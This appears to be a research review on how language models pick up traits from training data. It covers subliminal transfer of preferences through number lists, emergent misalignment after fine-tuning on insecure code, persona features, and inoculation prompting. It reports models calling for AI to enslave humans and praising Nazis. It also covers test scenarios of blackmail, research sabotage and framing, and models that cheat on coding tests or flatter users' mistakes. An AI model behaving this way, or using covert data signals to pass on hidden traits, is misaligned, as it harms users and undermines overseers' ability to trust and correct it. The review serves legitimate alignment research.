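The original model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, student models named them in up to 50.4% of answers with the default prompt in place, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed it. The rate without the prompt was about the same at every LoRA rank, so even the small rise from 8.9% may have come from removing the prompt rather than from the training.

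Using the same prompt in training and testing didn't guarantee transfer either. The table gives the highest result at any rank for three prompts used this way.

| System prompt | Wolf | Eagle | Cat | Owl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, naming Qwen and Alibaba Cloud | 50.4% | 71.9% | 39.0% | 21.4% |
| The same, but naming Claude and Anthropic | 75.8% | 14.9% | 2.6% | 41.9% |
| Nonsense about ceiling fans and carburettors | 10.8% | 46.2% | 3.7% | 22.0% |
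| Original model, before training | 8.9% | 4.7% | 9.5% | 1.3% |

These prompts are all unrelated to animals, yet changing the names in the default prompt strengthened the transfer for wolves and owls and eliminated it for cats. Results also varied with which lists were randomly sampled from the teacher, more than with randomness in training.

Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA addition on or off at individual tokens. The students kept most of their new preference when the addition was on only at the word "Qwen", and lost most of it when the addition was off only at that word. The preference apparently depended on a word that appeared in every training example.

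Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default prompt used in training, so their results don't answer this part of the criticism. The Pythia experiments partly answer it, because those models only continue text, with no system prompt or chat formatting, and preferences still transferred. Nief and colleagues' students, however, lost the effect when trained without chat formatting. A shared prompt therefore matters a lot in some models but isn't a general requirement.

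### Students built from a different model

The theorem behind subliminal learning assumes that the teacher and student start with the same parameters. It doesn't rule out transfer between other pairs, but in the original experiments, traits mostly failed to pass between different models. The AI company Anthropic reported on its alignment blog in 2025 that the exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which were probably developed from the same partly trained model.

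Tang and colleagues tested this more systematically with versions of Pythia that differ in their random starting parameters, the order of their training data, or both. Some versions that were supposed to have different starting parameters had the same ones as the original, so the team first trained replacements.

| What the teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
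|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The controls trained on numbers from a model that had no induced preference. A student "beat every control" if it gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control did, which rarely happens by luck. Among pairs with neither feature in common, 5,010 students beat every control. When the researchers shuffled the labels of the two groups 20,000 times for these pairs, 95% of the shuffles produced 586 or fewer.

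Transfer between separately trained models therefore does occur, but it is usually weak or absent. Only 19% of the students beat every control, which is far above chance, and half of those gained less than 0.8 percentage points. This median overstates the typical student's gain because it excludes the students that failed. The 19% also depends on which training settings the researchers tried, and the strongest results often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability. Still, one student gained 61 percentage points, so large effects are possible.

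Preferences also passed between Pythia and OLMo, another family of open models with a different architecture. In these pairings, 14% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 2.5 points. Feng and colleagues found similar transfer in larger models. They trained a Llama student on a million lists from a Qwen model that preferred cats. The student then named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Qwen students trained on the same lists named cats in 57% to 80% of their answers.

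Blank and colleagues offer a reason for the gap. Adding a trait's steering vector to a model generally made it better at predicting numbers that the same model had written when prompted with that trait. But adding OLMo's vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Learning the vector would therefore improve a student's predictions less if the student were built from a different model than the teacher.

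Tang and colleagues got more consistent results when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities. A preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But those probabilities include the probability of "bear", so the trait was not really absent from the training signal. In a related experiment, almost none of the preference passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one once the researchers removed animal names from the comparison.

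### Learning from number frequencies alone

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the signal depends on the order of the numbers. They counted how often each number came first in a teacher's lists, then made new lists by drawing every number at random according to those frequencies. No number in the new lists depended on the prompt or on the numbers before it.

In Pythia, students trained on these lists still showed 40% to 92% of the original transfer, across four animals and three versions of the model. In OLMo, they showed only 5% to 36%. In earlier experiments with larger chat models, by contrast, shuffling a teacher's numbers across its lists had removed most of the transfer.

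One possible reason for the difference is that the Pythia teachers wrote very short lists, in which the order of the numbers can carry little signal. The researchers had trained these teachers on sentences that ended right after an animal's name, which apparently also taught them to stop early. The median dog-loving teacher averaged about two numbers per list, compared with about 13 for the original model.

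In Pythia, at least, someone could therefore detect much of the signal by counting the numbers and comparing the counts with those in lists from the original model. They would find that some numbers were too common, but they still wouldn't know that this had anything to do with dogs.

### Skills and images

Feng and colleagues repeated two of the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues on more complicated traits. Letter counting transferred about equally well at ranks 1 to 128, and full fine-tuning produced about half as much improvement. The rule about answering in French after a woman's name transferred best at ranks 3 to 8 and not at all under full fine-tuning, even though the fully fine-tuned students matched the teacher's probabilities for the numbers just as closely. A conditional rule may need a larger change to the model than a favourite animal does, but each experiment used only one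 teacher.

The evidence that students can learn to predict a random network is weaker. A linear formula fitted to examples of the task explained 27% of the variation in the network's outputs, not far below the best student's 38%. Two other random networks gave weaker results. Dubiński and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and say the amount of transfer is sensitive to the setup.

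Traits learned from numbers can also affect how a model processes images. Amjith and colleagues used lists of numbers to train student models that handle both text and pictures. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of unrelated pictures, such as scenes and clouds, moved towards the student's representations of the teacher's favourite thing. The movement was small for animals and colours, averaging about 5% of the distance between pictures of the favourite and pictures of other things in the same category.

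They then used the students to process the prompts for an image generator. With a cat student, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced a cat 8.9 percentage points more often than with the original model. Colours and art styles barely changed. The researchers reported results for most of the animals on different prompts, such as "A creature of the night" for owls, so the figures may not show how the students would affect other prompts.

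On two broader sets of prompts, the share of cat pictures rose by 17 and 25 percentage points for students of cat-loving teachers. It also rose for students of cat-hating teachers, by 8 and 15 points. As in the text experiments with cats, the students seem to have picked up the topic more reliably than the teacher's attitude to it.

### Which traits researchers test

Most teams find that some traits transfer and others don't, so their choice of examples matters. The original experiments with Qwen2.5-7B found transfer for only four animals: cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. In the image experiments by Hatami and colleagues, the effect was largest for pandas in one small model, and its strength varied with the animal, the model and how the model generated numbers. Tang and colleagues chose animals that their models already ranked highly. This was a sensible way to get a measurable effect,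 but we can learn little from it about less popular animals.

As in priming research, a team that runs many tests can expect some false positives. If it tests 16 animals, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 56% even if nothing transfers. False positives can't explain a jump from 3% to 87%, so selective reporting is a smaller threat here than in social priming. But selective reporting can still make transfer look more general than it is.

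Negative results can also be misleading. Rabbits and frogs had failed to transfer in the steering-vector experiments, but Feng and colleagues got strong transfer for both at rank 1 by carefully tuning the step size. Leopards still didn't transfer reliably. An earlier post by Feng (2026), *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, describes a training run in which the probability of "cat" rose steadily for about a thousand steps before the student's answers changed. The software that generated the answers excluded unlikely words, so the preference didn't show up until "cat" was likely enough to be chosen.

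One remedy is to choose the traits in advance, train a student for each, and test every student on every trait. The results form a confusion matrix. In this invented example, each entry is the change in how often a student names an animal, in percentage points.

| Teacher's favourite | Student names cats | Student names owls | Student names wolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +9 | 0 | +8 |
| Owl | 0 | +6 | +8 |
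| Wolf | 0 | 0 | +8 |

Every student gained 8 points for wolves, whatever animal its teacher preferred, so a researcher who tested only wolves would report a gain that didn't depend on the teacher's preference. Publishing the whole matrix of teachers' favourites and students' answers would reveal such failures. The average gain is about 7.7 points on the diagonal, where the student's answer matches the teacher's favourite, and about 2.7 elsewhere. The difference of 5 points estimates how much naming a particular animal depends on having a teacher that loves it.

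Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, produced real matrices of this kind for 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours, using five models and several types of training data. For each student, they measured how much more probable each of the 30 answers had become. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own favourite. The favourite still came first in about 25% of cases, compared with the one in 30, or about 3%, expected if it had no special status.

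The gains also tended to go to related answers. For example, a teacher with a preference for emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". This pattern appeared in all 30 tested combinations of model, trait category and training method.

Related traits therefore complicate the comparison between the diagonal and the rest of the matrix. If a teacher that prefers emerald makes its student favour green, that shift is part of what the student absorbed, and subtracting it as background would understate the transfer.

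## What do networks infer about character from narrow training data?

Behaviour can spread much further than from emerald to green when the training data has an ordinary, readable meaning. A model trained on examples of a single bad habit, or on a handful of harmless facts, can behave differently in conversations that look nothing like those examples.

### Insecure code

The best-known case is an experiment that Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported in a February 2025 preprint and describe in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer. None of the requests mentioned security, and every answer was code with a security flaw and no comment or explanation.

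The researchers then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o rated the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers 20% of the time. Some called for AI to enslave humans or praised Nazi ideology. The original model gave no misaligned answers. After fine-tuning, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

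Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They chose the eight questions themselves, so the 20% is not an estimate of how often such a model would misbehave in everyday use.

A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned. A more informative control kept the insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for vulnerabilities, for example for teaching. That model did not become broadly misaligned either, although it had learned to write the same code. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that misalignment depends on the intent the answers seem to show, since giving flawed code to someone who wants it is helpful, but slipping it into an unsuspecting person's program is not.

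The models trained on insecure code typically still refused harmful requests, so the training hadn't simply removed their safeguards. Models trained to comply with such requests did comply, but they didn't show the insecure-code models' broad misalignment.

The form of the question also mattered. The insecure-code model gave more misaligned answers when it had to write them as Python or JSON, two formats that programmers use. Some models that had seemed unaffected gave misaligned answers only in this form. In another experiment, the training data was lists of numbers from a model told to be evil, which often included numbers like 666. The resulting misalignment was strongest when the questions were laid out like the training prompts. (Lists without such numbers can also pass on misalignment, as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* showed.)

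Other teams have produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, with misalignment rates of up to 40%. But a few bad examples may not be enough. Betley and colleagues cite one set of experiments in which at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared.

### Harmless facts about one person

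Training data can also change a model's behaviour without containing any examples of bad behaviour. Researchers fine-tuned models on short first-person answers about topics such as favourite music and daily habits. Each answer was true of Adolf Hitler, but none identified him by itself. The models began to answer as Hitler, including on unrelated subjects.

Berczi, Kim and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1 and 90 facts in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. The model identified as Hitler in 71% of answers to questions such as "What is your name and last name?" after two passes through the data, and in 99% after five.

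In 2026, the same researchers placed the facts in the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, without fine-tuning it. About six facts were enough for the model to identify as Hitler half the time. Its answers to five unrelated questions also became more harmful, and their average alignment score fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler almost as readily, but its alignment score stayed between 70 and 80 even with 32 facts.

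A reader who tried to repeat the experiment found that Llama often commented on the pattern, such as by remarking that the user seemed to be assembling somebody's profile. Berczi and colleagues had also seen this and agreed that a prompted persona is largely role-play, but their early results suggest that this is less true after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was also harder to undo. When they put ordinary AI-assistant answers in the prompt, the model fine-tuned for two passes through the facts regained 68% of its lost alignment, while the model fine-tuned for five regained only 14%.

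### Preferences and opinions in everyday text

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that a preference for something like a country or a politician could pass between different families of models through ordinary written answers, even after they had filtered out references to it. Lists of numbers rarely transmit much between such models. Prose allows choices of tone and emphasis, so part of the signal may lie in the text's meaning, which any model could pick up, but this is a guess.

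There is less evidence that models absorb people's opinions from neutral feedback. In one small exploratory experiment, researchers fine-tuned four copies of a model with half a billion parameters. They trained each copy on the choices of people from one country (the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico), who had picked the better of two replies in uncontroversial conversations. The copies picked up slight differences in style, with the American one using more colons and the British one more question marks. But on survey questions about politics and society, no copy reliably matched its own country's opinions best. Each copy learned from only about 600 choices, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

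### Characters learned in pretraining

One explanation for why training on flawed code can lead a model to praise Nazis is that the model already has a representation of the kind of character who might do both. A language model first learns to predict text by and about a huge variety of people and fictional characters. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose that later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On their account, each training example makes the Assistant more like whoever would have given that response to that prompt. Someone who hides flaws in a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training strengthens malice in general.

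Berczi and colleagues describe the process in terms of probability. In simplified form, each example changes the odds of one character against another:

new odds = old odds × P(response | first character) / P(response | second character)

If a malicious character is 50 times as likely as a helpful one to hide a flaw, a single example of a hidden flaw multiplies the odds of malice by 50. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would be about equally likely to supply it, so the example would barely change the odds. That would explain the result of the control in which users requested the flawed code.

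The same formula can produce the sudden change in the Hitler experiment. If the odds of the Hitler identity start at 1 to 729 and each fact triples them, they are 1 to 27 after three facts, 1 to 1 after six, and 27 to 1 after nine.

Marks and colleagues compare the requested-code control to raising a child. A child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, but a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. The comparison illustrates the idea but isn't evidence that models work this way.

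Better evidence comes from models' internal activations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues looked for features, which are patterns in these activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. Training on narrow, incorrect data strengthened several features that the researchers link to misaligned characters. Misbehaviour became more common when they strengthened one of these, a "toxic persona" feature, and less common when they suppressed it. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. A little further training on harmless data, even on an unrelated subject, could reverse the misalignment, which suggests that the first round of training had not erased the model's ordinary behaviour.

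Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening individual features made previously aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The strengthening experiments are good evidence that the features can cause misbehaviour, but the search is weaker evidence about their origin, because a feature might respond to villain stories without having come from them.

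Background knowledge also affects what a model learns from its examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they were supposed to behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning. Models trained on different documents learned different values.

### Problems with the persona account

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that narrow training often changes a model's behaviour without a matching change in how it describes itself. Of six models that had become harmful in different ways, three, including the one trained on insecure code, always chose the description of an aligned AI as the better match for themselves. This is evidence against the idea that narrow training selects a single malicious character, because behaviour and self-description should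 then change together.

Emergent misalignment also seems to change a model more deeply than playing a character does. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using only a model's activations, with scores scaled so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play historical characters added only 0.05 to the scores of falsehoods those characters believed. In an emergently misaligned version of the model, the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

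When a challenger said that many experts disagreed, the role-playing models maintained their false claims 14% of the time, while the misaligned model did so 56% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of model were challenged on different claims. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may measure something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

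This result doesn't refute the persona account, since a change to the Assistant's own character could well go deeper than a temporary role. More intensive character training did raise the scores by 0.12 more than ordinary role-play training. But the account is flexible enough to fit a lot of evidence that seems to contradict it. For example, when a model makes mistakes that no person would make, Marks and colleagues suggest that it is simulating a human-like character badly. They are unsure how completely the account explains what AI assistants do.

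### Ordinary generalisation

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that fine-tuning changes a model's answers most for prompts that the original model already represents in much the same way as the training data, and that an evil character isn't needed to explain emergent misalignment.

To test this, they took 822 prompts that people had given to chatbots and that a model could answer harmfully. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded the original model's activations on each of these prompts and on the prompts in a harmful dataset. They averaged the activations for the dataset and calculated

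distance = 1 − cos(activations for the prompt, average for the dataset)

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction, so similar prompts have a small distance. After the model was fine-tuned on the harmful data, GPT-5.4 rated its answers from 0 to 100 for harm. Prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

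The correlation of −0.73 probably makes individual answers look more predictable than they are. Li, Dai and colleagues grouped the prompts by distance, up to 20 at a time, and appear to have correlated the group averages. Averaging 20 answers removes most of the variation unrelated to distance, so a correlation of about −0.23 between single prompts would be enough to produce −0.73 between groups. For three of the four datasets (all but insecure code), closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

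Their other experiments show how much the details of the data matter. Rewriting examples in a different format without changing their content, such as turning bad medical advice into code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. They also tested whether misaligned models share one internal direction for misalignment, which researchers could remove. A version of OLMo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the direction found in that model reduced the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

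Li, Dai and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with simply telling a model to be evil. On a broader set of prompts, distance predicted harm well in four fine-tuned models (an average correlation of −0.75) but not in the same models when instructed to be evil (−0.08). They take this as evidence that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. However, the correlations behind the second average ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, and in OLMo the instruction produced almost the same pattern as fine-tuning, so the contrast is less clear than the averages suggest.

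The two explanations could both be right, since a model could acquire something like a malicious character that appears mainly in contexts resembling its training. Distance from the training data helps predict which prompts will get harmful answers, but it doesn't explain why training on flawed code produces hostility to humans when the flaws are hidden and not when someone asked for them. The persona account explains that difference, but it does little to explain why turning the same bad advice into code halves the effect.

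### Good behaviour that doesn't spread

Anthropic has found that training a model on a few examples of good behaviour often fails to make it good in general, although the experiments above might suggest otherwise. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional tests in which Anthropic's model Claude could achieve a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI declined to do such things.

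| Additional training | Misaligned behaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about ethics | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

Training on scenarios like the tests did not improve the model's behaviour in separate, broader audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

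The advice data worked better in the broader audit, even though the user faced the dilemma in those conversations and Claude only discussed it. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment.

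Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training still often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The persona account may explain why explanations help. Many kinds of character might pass up a chance to blackmail someone, including one who never noticed the chance, but far fewer would explain convincingly why blackmail was wrong. The advice results are harder to explain by similarity alone, because conversations that looked much less like the tests worked at least as well as scenarios built to resemble the tests. But Kutasov and colleagues judged resemblance by content, and the two kinds of data might compare quite differently with the tests if similarity were measured by the model's activations.

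## Do the same conditions govern learning in people and in networks?

What a language model learns from its training examples depends partly on the material that accompanies them, such as the reasons Claude gave for behaving well. It also depends on how often the examples repeat, how varied they are and what order they come in. The same factors affect what people learn. A few researchers have given people and networks the same task, which allows the fairest comparison. But nearly all of these tasks involve learning rules or labels, so they provide only indirect evidence about how traits are absorbed.

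### Repetition and variety

Psychologists have used neural networks to model implicit learning since about 1990. In 1990, Jeffrey Elman described a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and predicts the next. It keeps a copy of its internal activity from the previous step, so earlier items can affect its predictions. Elman trained one on sentences with the spaces removed. Its errors were usually largest at the start of a word and shrank as the word went on, so a jump in error marked a word boundary, much as a low transitional probability does for infants.

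In 1991, Axel Cleeremans and James McClelland used the same kind of network to model people's performance on a serial reaction time task in which the positions followed an artificial grammar. With practice, both the people and the network became sensitive to longer runs of earlier positions. The network learned only by adjusting its predictions after each error, so a learner can behave as if it knows a grammar without having worked out any rules.

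Models of this kind usually had far more training than the people they were meant to model. Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues (2019), in *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?*, made the amounts nearly equal. Their 56 participants judged 480 letter strings and were told after each answer whether it was right, while the networks trained on 500 strings, once each. Recurrent networks and simpler networks that take in the whole string at once both learned the grammars, but the recurrent networks came closer to human performance. However, the researchers had chosen the network settings, from hundreds, whose final scores were closest to people's, so some of the resemblance resulted from that selection.

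Today's language models use a different design, the transformer. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) gave 530 people and many small transformers the same task. On each trial, a ring of seven images and seven numbers surrounded a central image. The central image also appeared in the ring, and the correct answer was always the number three steps clockwise from that copy. Nobody told the participants this rule, but they learned from feedback after each trial.

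There were two ways to succeed. A learner could memorise the number that went with each image, which is in-weights learning in a network. Or it could find the rule and read each answer from the ring, which the researchers count as in-context learning. (A transformer has to store the rule in its parameters, but it doesn't have to store the individual answers.)

The researchers varied how often images repeated, making the frequency of the k-th most common image proportional to

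1/k^α

All the images are equally common when α = 0, while a single image accounts for 92% of trials when α = 4. The tests afterwards used new images, where only the rule helps, and familiar images missing from the ring, where only memory helps. Guessing would be correct about 10% of the time.

| Training | Learner | Correct using the rule | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied (α = 0) | People | 86% | 7% |
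| Varied (α = 0) | Transformers | About 100% | About 10% |
| Repetitive (α = 4) | People | 17% | 97% |
| Repetitive (α = 4) | Transformers | About 10% | About 100% |

The switch came at around α = 1 in both people and networks, and a preregistered replication with new participants found the same pattern. People also scored about equally well during training whichever distribution they saw, so their training scores didn't show what they had learned. Judging a language model by its performance on its training task has the same problem.

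When half the trials were varied and half were repetitive, 62% of transformers and 34% of people learned to do both. Two older network designs learned the training task but not how to use the ring, so people resembled transformers here rather than neural networks in general.

This is the best direct evidence that repetition and variety affect people and networks in the same way. But the participants were trying to get the answers right, so it isn't evidence about implicit learning. The result loosely resembles subliminal learning, where many different lists of numbers passed on a preference better than fewer lists repeated many times. In subliminal learning, though, the network stores both the memorised lists and the preference in its parameters.

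A transformer can also generalise differently from information in its parameters than from information in its prompt. Suppose a learner sees that red squares and red circles are called "dax" and blue circles are called "wug", and then has to name a blue square. If it has learned a colour rule, it will say "wug". If it compares the blue square with each example, it will say either, because the red square and the blue circle are equally similar to it. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues found that small transformers followed the rule when they had learned the examples through training, but split their answers when the examples were in the prompt. A language model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule even from the prompt. Psychologists have long argued over whether people learn artificial grammars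 as rules or as stored examples, and this result suggests that a single system could do either.

Frequency can affect people and language models differently. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) gave two OpenAI models, gpt-4o and o3-mini, text versions of earlier experiments with artificial languages. All the learning took place in the prompt. One experiment used nine invented nouns, some of which formed their plural with "-ka". The table shows how often learners gave a new noun that ending.

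| Learner | Five of the nine nouns take "-ka" | Three of the nine take "-ka" |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 65% | 52% |
| Children | 92% | 17% |
| o3-mini | 76% | 57% |
| gpt-4o | 42% | 5% |

The adults and o3-mini used the ending about as often as they had encountered it, since the nouns that took it were common. The number of different nouns that took the ending had a much stronger effect on the children and gpt-4o.

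In a second experiment, people learned a small grammar better when its marker words appeared more often, but frequency made no difference to either model. The models also tended to reject sentences. Half of the test sentences were grammatical, but o3-mini rejected nearly all of them, and gpt-4o accepted about 60% of the grammatical ones and none of the others. This may reflect the models' tendency to reject sentences more than what they had learned. Ma and Xu ran each version of the grammar only five times per model, and both models are now old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

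### The order of training

A teacher helping someone tell two categories apart can show all the examples of one and then all the examples of the other (blocked training), or shuffle them together (interleaved training). *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, by Russin, Pavlick and Frank, describes earlier work in which people did better with blocked training if a simple rule separated the categories (d = 0.47) and with interleaved training if no simple rule did (d = 0.33). In another earlier experiment, people learned where coloured animals belonged on a grid, with colour setting one coordinate and species the other. After blocked training, 47 of 58 people could place new combinations of colour and species, compared with 36 of 60 after interleaved training.

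A transformer with no prior training did better with interleaved examples whether or not there was a simple rule. When Russin and colleagues trained it on one category and then the other, the second round of training overwrote what it had learned in the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

After training on many similar tasks, a transformer could learn a new one from examples in its input, and it showed both of the human patterns. When a task had a simple rule, the transformer could work out the answers from the examples, so it made few errors and its parameters barely changed. It made many errors when there was no simple rule, and the resulting changes to its parameters could make it forget what it had learned earlier.

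The advantage of blocked training came partly from the practice tasks, which were also blocked. Better evidence comes from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which had no such practice. Both did better on the grid task when the examples in the prompt came in blocks.

Russin and colleagues also found that making a task harder in the short term could improve later memory. When they partly blocked the transformer's access to the examples in its input, it learned more slowly and made more errors, but retained more in its parameters. They cite human studies in which people who had to keep more in mind also learned more slowly but remembered more later.

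People and transformers differ more clearly in how they respond to the order of training. In one of the experiments with the ring of images, 50 people saw the varied trials before the repetitive ones, and another 50 saw them in the opposite order. Those who started with the varied trials were better at applying the rule to new images and no worse at remembering familiar ones. In both orders, transformers learned the strategy that suited the first half of training, then lost it in the second half. The benefit to people is uncertain because Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield also tested several other orders and found no other significant differences.

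Fine-tuning is a form of blocked training, because the new examples come after everything else. If forgetting were complete, a developer could remove an unwanted trait by training on good examples afterwards. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this by training GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Its misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost disappeared. But when asked to answer as a piece of code, it gave misaligned answers about 0.4% of the time, ten times the rate without that request. The rate is very low, but the original model gave no such answers, so some of the trait had survived.

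The order in which a learner picks up regularities can also matter. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained a transformer on an artificial grammar in which broad categories of words contained narrower ones. It had learned the broadest categories by step 24,000, the intermediate ones by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000. Some studies of children report the opposite order, with phrases built around particular verbs learned before general patterns. But the words children learn have meanings and the words in this grammar did not, so the difference may come from the material rather than the learner.

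### Attention

People usually have to attend to something to learn from it. In one version of contextual cueing, participants look for a T of a known colour, so they can ignore shapes in another colour. When only the layout of the ignored shapes repeats, people don't reliably find the T faster. But in 2005, Jiang and Leung reported that this layout did help once they swapped the colours, so that people had to attend to the shapes they had been ignoring. They concluded that people had learned the layout while ignoring it but couldn't use it until they attended to it.

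That experiment had only 20 participants. Four later preregistered experiments, with 257 people in total, found no sign of such hidden learning. Repeating the layout of the attended shapes made people faster in all four, but repeating the ignored layout made little difference, before or after the colours were swapped. This isn't conclusive, because the swap also removed most of the benefit for attended layouts, so the test could have concealed learning of either kind. Experiments in which people learn a sequence while a second task distracts them have had mixed results. Still, there is little good evidence that people learn much about the layout of shapes they are ignoring. This fits the experiments on faint motion, where people learned only the direction that coincided with the letters they were looking for.

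A network has no such filter by default. Any token that counts towards the loss can change the parameters, whether or not it matters to the task. Developers often exclude the prompt from the loss and count only the response, as Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did in some of the experiments in *Inoculation Prompting*. But the developer makes that choice, and every token of the response still counts, including all of a teacher's numbers.

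Transformers also have a mechanism called attention, which sets how much each input token influences the model's internal representation of the others. In the ring task, it links the central image to its match and to the right number. It doesn't determine which tokens the model learns from. Even a token that receives almost no attention adds to the loss if the model has to predict it.

How much a token changes the parameters depends partly on how unexpected it is. The model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to

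1 − p

In standard next-token training, the push to raise the correct token's score (its logit) equals one minus the probability the network gave that token. The push is 0.9 for a token with a probability of 0.1, but only 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. A network therefore learns little from tokens it already predicts with high probability, but an improbable token produces a large push even if it is irrelevant.

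### Explaining the trait away

This suggests that developers can stop a model from learning something in its training data by making it less surprising. In inoculation prompting, developers put a request for the unwanted trait in front of each training example, then leave the request out when they use the model.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When each training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals. Suppose that the first Spanish word of an answer has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The push towards Spanish, which is one minus that probability, then falls from 0.99 to 0.1. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so the model still has to learn to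 use them.

The method also reduced more serious traits. Tan and colleagues trained models on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including one of insecure code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example almost eliminated misaligned answers to other questions, although the models still wrote insecure code. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the flaws did not have this effect.

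In a preliminary test, telling a student model during training that it loved owls also prevented subliminal learning of that preference. Without such a prompt, GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal about 10% of the time before training and 25% after training on about 30,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model that loved owls. Telling the student that it hated owls also prevented the increase, but telling it that it loved birds did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the student mainly learns to make the word "owl" more prominent, which would fit the finding that students of cat-hating teachers also named cats more often.

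If inoculation works by making a trait unsurprising, the best instructions should be those that bring it out most strongly before training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on traits such as cheating on coding tests and agreeing with users' mistakes. In four cases, instructions that brought out the trait more strongly also tended to prevent learning better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In a fifth, where the trait was cheating, none of the instructions brought it out, but they still reduced how much cheating the model learned, so surprise is probably not the whole explanation.

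The wording of an instruction can matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's tendency to agree with mistakes, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that requests for harmful behaviour often fail to produce it, perhaps because the model refuses, and that asking the model to play a villainous advisor worked better at bringing out misalignment.

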